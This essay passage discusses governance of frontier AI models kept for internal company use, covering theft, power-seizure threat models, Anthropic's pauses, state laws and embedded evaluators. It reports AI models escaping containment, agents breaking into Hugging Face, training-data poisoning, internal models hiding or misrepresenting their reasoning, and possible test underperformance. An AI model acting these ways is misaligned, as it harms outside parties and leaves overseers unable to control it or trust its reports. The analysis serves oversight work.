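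The gatekeeper also has little reason to look for substitutes, since their existence would reduce its power. A restriction could therefore expire after a fixed time unless the gatekeeper showed it was still needed. A six-month limit would force a review at about the time a substitute was likely to appear, given the usual lag of open-weight models. The same limit should apply to a government, which could otherwise keep a temporary restriction in place for years without having to explain it.

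## Capabilities kept inside the company

A rule that lifts a restriction once good substitutes appear depends on someone outside the company comparing them with the restricted model. If only the developer's staff use a model, outsiders may not even know it exists. Developers already use new models for their own coding and research before release, a practice known as internal deployment. In the extreme case, a developer would use a model internally and never release it.

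Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 of them thought companies or governments would increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for themselves. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about a model that could speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep it internal and a fifth expected a public release. The sample is small and self-selected, since only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part.

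Those who expected a release cited money more often than any other reason. One startup founder pointed out that AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and need growing revenue to do it. Anthropic has since raised $81 billion in a stock market listing, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It could therefore afford to hold a model back for a while, though it now has public shareholders who may object.

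### The case for internal use only

A developer knows its employees, can log everything they do with a model and can cut any of them off at once. Customers can't jailbreak the model, and competitors can't distil it because they never see its answers. The public can still get some of the benefits, because the company can publish results. For example, if employees used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that has resisted mathematicians for more than 150 years, anyone could read the proof without getting access to a model that could also be used for hacking.

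The strongest support for internal use comes from the developers' own staff. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. The sources say that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. People at both companies have debated keeping future models for internal use, which would be a compromise between these positions.

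The article gives no test scores, so readers can't tell how large the gap is. But the sources describe the same problem at two rival companies, which makes it harder to dismiss as one company's marketing.

Their account also weakens the case for internal use. Limiting who can use a model protects against misuse, but protects much less against a model that breaks out of a test environment on its own. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson is right about dangers from the model itself or from thieves, but keeping a model internal does reduce the number of people who could misuse it.

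### Theft, misbehaviour and surprise

A thief who steals a model that is already on sale remains behind its developer. AI Frontiers points out that a thief has to take the newest internal model to reach the frontier, so that model is the most valuable target. In 2025, Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with the second of RAND's five security levels, well below the level meant to stop the most capable states. The same year, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at Elon Musk's company xAI.

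Companies have improved their security since then, but they had a lot to fix. In late 2026, Anthropic found and repaired more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The count doesn't show how many were serious, but Anthropic already had models it considered dangerous while these issues existed.

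An internal model can also cause harm without being stolen. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that internal models often have fewer safeguards than public ones and more access to the company's systems. They may be able to read private code, start training runs and give instructions to other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running on unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that had never had the chance to test those models.

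If staff use a faulty model to build its successor, the fault may spread. AI Frontiers cites an experiment in which researchers manipulated a model's output by adding as few as 100 poisoned examples to its training data. A saboteur who corrupted an internal model could similarly affect every model that it later helped to train. The same could happen without a saboteur if the internal model had picked up bad behaviour in its own training.

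Secrecy also shortens the time society has to prepare. Toner's adaptation buffer helps only once defenders know what is coming. If a rival matches a model six months after the developer first uses it internally, and the developer says nothing for the first five, defenders have one month to prepare. A developer can avoid this by describing the capability without releasing the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview after six weeks of internal use.

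Even with full disclosure, internal use limits what defenders can do. The developer's staff can scan open-source software and report the flaws they find, but they can't scan a bank's private code unless the bank hands it over. Project Glasswing avoided this problem by letting organisations run the model on their own systems.

### Exclusive access and seizures of power

Exclusive use also gives the people who control a model an advantage over everyone else. In 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described how a small group could use such an advantage to seize power, even in an established democracy. They were considering future systems that surpass human experts at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons development. Exclusive access to these abilities is one of their three risk factors. The other two are AI systems that openly serve a single leader and systems that their makers have secretly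 trained to be loyal to someone.

The argument starts from the fact that people who seize power have always needed helpers. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse or warn others. Suppose a plot needs *n* people, and each has an independent chance *q* of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

If each person involved has a 5% chance (*q*) of exposing a plot, one that needs 100 people has a 0.6% chance of staying secret, while one that needs ten has a 60% chance. The 5% is invented, and the calculation ignores the influence that real conspirators have on one another, but it shows why a plot becomes much easier if it needs fewer people.

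Sufficiently capable AI could do the helpers' work. Copies of a model could plan operations, break into networks and write propaganda, and a version without safeguards would not refuse. These copies would help a plotter much less if everyone else had equally good AI to defend themselves. The argument therefore also depends on one developer getting well ahead, which could happen if AI took over most of that developer's research and each model sped up work on the next.

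Within that company, a few executives, or government officials with authority over them, could control both the best model and enough computers to run a vast number of copies of it. They would have to use their lead before anyone caught up. They might begin by gaining money and influence, some of it legally, and act openly only once nobody could stop them.

The size of the lead is the most doubtful part. OpenAI matched Anthropic's hacking models within about three months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A few months may be too short to turn a better model into control of a country. But past leads are a poor guide if research speeds up at only one company, which is harder to rule out given METR's estimate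 that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled. A government that controlled several companies' internal models would also have no domestic rival, however close together those companies were.

The need for physical force is another obstacle. A group that can break into every network in a country still needs soldiers to obey it, or at least not to intervene. Until armies depend heavily on AI, exclusive access looks more useful for gaining influence or disabling opponents than for taking over a government.

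The AI might also refuse to obey, but a disobedient AI could be dangerous too. The plotters would have to trust AI systems with the most important work and could hardly recruit independent staff to supervise them. If those systems had aims of their own, the plot would make it easier for them to take power themselves.

Giving everyone the model would end the exclusivity but allow the misuse the restriction was meant to prevent. Davidson and colleagues instead recommend sharing the best systems with several stakeholders, enforcing rules against misuse and auditing models for secret loyalties. A few independent institutions with access could check one another without a public release. By this standard, internal-only use is the worst arrangement. The US government's 30-day review helps only a little, because the only outsider it adds is the government, which is already very powerful.

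Nobody has produced evidence that anyone at an AI company is planning such a thing, but the worry is common in the field. Field and colleagues heard concerns about concentration of power and AI progress behind closed doors more often than any others. Some precautions would also take little effort, such as requiring two people to approve any use of a model without safeguards and keeping logs that neither of them can delete.

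### Anthropic's pauses in November 2026

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei described steps that keep new models inside Anthropic for longer or limit what its staff do with them. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal deployment of one. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for capabilities research (work to make later models more capable). It had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model act as its developer intends). Amodei called these first steps towards a legal framework he wants for the whole industry.

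The pause on release lengthens the time during which only Anthropic has its newest models, but the 14-day wait gives the company two weeks less of that time to use each model to build the next one. Unless the release pause is brief, the public will wait much longer for a new model than Anthropic's researchers will.

Amodei recommends that the law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times as long as the one Anthropic adopted. The Straits Times sees the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. A company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up, but a legal requirement would slow all the companies it covered.

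Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project to estimate how much each measure would slow progress. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is longer because the wait applies again to each new model.

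The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. A company that could use minor upgrades immediately would lose less time. Lifland also stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

By the model's estimate, the six-week delay in pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving existing models and their methods in the meantime, so they will start the delayed run with better methods. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Lifland is right, Anthropic would lose much less than six weeks of its lead.

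Lifland wants to go much further, with a pause in AI research and an international agreement, because he thinks learning to make superintelligent AI safe will take many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such AI first. If the safety work does take years, a company with a lead of a few months can't finish it by keeping its models internal unless its rivals also hold back.

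### Which laws reach internal use

Most AI rules resemble product regulation, which applies when a company puts something on the market. Kwon and Casper examined how far the main rules of 2025 cover models that never leave the company. They found that the American state laws address internal use most explicitly but leave important terms undefined.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. They must review these assessments before they use a model "extensively internally", but the law doesn't define "extensively". They must also send the state confidential summaries of the assessments. Kwon and Casper describe these summaries as quarterly, although the statute allows a developer to set another reasonable schedule if it informs the state in writing. New York's RAISE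 Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly identical provisions.

EU law is less clear than the study suggests. The EU's AI Act applies when a provider puts an AI system into service for its own use. A recital, one of the introductory passages that guide the Act's interpretation, adds that a provider who builds its own model into such a system should be treated as having placed the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models that companies use internally for real work.

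But the same recital exempts models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, as long as the use does not affect people's rights. A company would struggle to claim this exemption for a model it uses to build its next commercial product, but might succeed for one it uses only to prove theorems. A company could also argue that a system it runs solely for staff in California has not entered service in the EU.

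| Rule | Does it cover internal use? | What the developer has to report | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but "extensive" use has no definition | Confidential risk summaries; serious incidents within 15 days | No register of developers; no independent check of the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined term | Confidential risk summaries; serious incidents within 72 hours; registration every two years | No protection for whistleblowers; applies only to models with a link to New York |
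| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, if the model does operational work in the EU | A general safety framework; serious incidents | Detailed reports on a model are due only when it goes on the market |
| Proposed US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | In principle | Code, training data and weights, if the government asks | The ban on deploying a model without complying applies only to external release |

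Both state laws shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But they require a public report on a model only when the developer gives it to someone else. A company that keeps its best model internal can therefore tell the public less about it than it must about a weaker model it sells.

Assessments can also become outdated. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on private code and connecting it to new tools. By March, the model might be able to do much more, even though no single change was large enough to require a new assessment under the company's own criteria. European rules require an update when a model changes materially, but again the company judges whether it has.

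A regulator also has to know that a model exists before it can ask the right questions about it. New York's register will identify the developers but not their internal models. Employees may be the only people able to report a hidden model, but SB 53 protects only those whose job involves managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who just uses the model might not qualify.

Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could begin when a company relies on a model for important work, or when its total computing use passes a fixed threshold. Basing duties on reliance follows the risk more closely but depends on the company's own account of how it uses the model. A computing threshold is easier to check but would cover some harmless uses and miss some dangerous ones. Amodei proposes a simpler trigger, requiring a risk assessment each time a company begins to train a new frontier model or deploy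 it internally. He would also let the government block internal deployment if the risk to the public were unacceptable, under a process designed to avoid secret and arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes, because the science of assessing such risks is still weak.

None of the duties in the table requires a developer to say how its internal models compare with the models outsiders can use. A risk summary could be accurate and complete without revealing that the internal models were a year ahead.

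### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

One way to find out more is to put independent people inside the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued for slowing the improvement of AI models and proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic's reports on its own models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

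Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026, and OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* a month later.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six people from METR; other organisations have less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they may see | Roughly what an employee can see | What falls within each organisation's agreed scope |
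| What they may publish | Their own reports, which Anthropic cannot veto | Their own findings, though OpenAI can ask them to delay publication |
| What the company may redact | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |

OpenAI's arrangement brings in more organisations, so one of them may notice what another misses. But an agreed scope could leave out the newest model or the team that uses it most. Employee-like access is better for finding things that nobody thought to put in an agreement, although six people can follow only a small part of what a large company does.

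A company's right to redact an evaluator's report may matter more than the evaluator's right to see internal information. For example, Anthropic's redactions prevented readers from checking much of the reasoning behind METR's November assessment. Letting evaluators say what kind of evidence the company removed, and whether the published part alone would support the same conclusion, could reduce this problem.

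An evaluator could measure a hidden lead without revealing how the company achieved it. The simplest useful fact is the date staff began using a model. The evaluator could also give the best internal model and the best public ones the same private tests, with equal budgets and good scaffolds, and publish only the difference. Suppose the gap is 10 points on Epoch AI's general index. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, public models would need almost nine months to close it. If the pace doubled, they would need a little over four. Open-weight models are some months further behind, so defenders could add that lag to estimate how long they had before anyone could download an equally good model.

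For a particular danger, the cost of a task would be more informative than an index. An evaluator might find that building a certain kind of exploit costs $200 with the internal model and $5,000 with the best public model, or that the public model can't build it at all. This is the comparison used to define exclusive capability, applied to a model that outsiders can't test.

A result like this would show only that the company was ahead of the public. To show that nobody else had the capability, someone would also have to test its rivals' internal models. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle make that comparison if both companies agreed. The comparison would still not cover Google, the Chinese developers or any government's secret models.

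The models may make the measurement less reliable. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it. If a model also performed below its ability when it recognised a test, the evaluator would underestimate the lead. Records of what staff had done with the model in their ordinary work would be a useful check, and only someone inside the company could see them.
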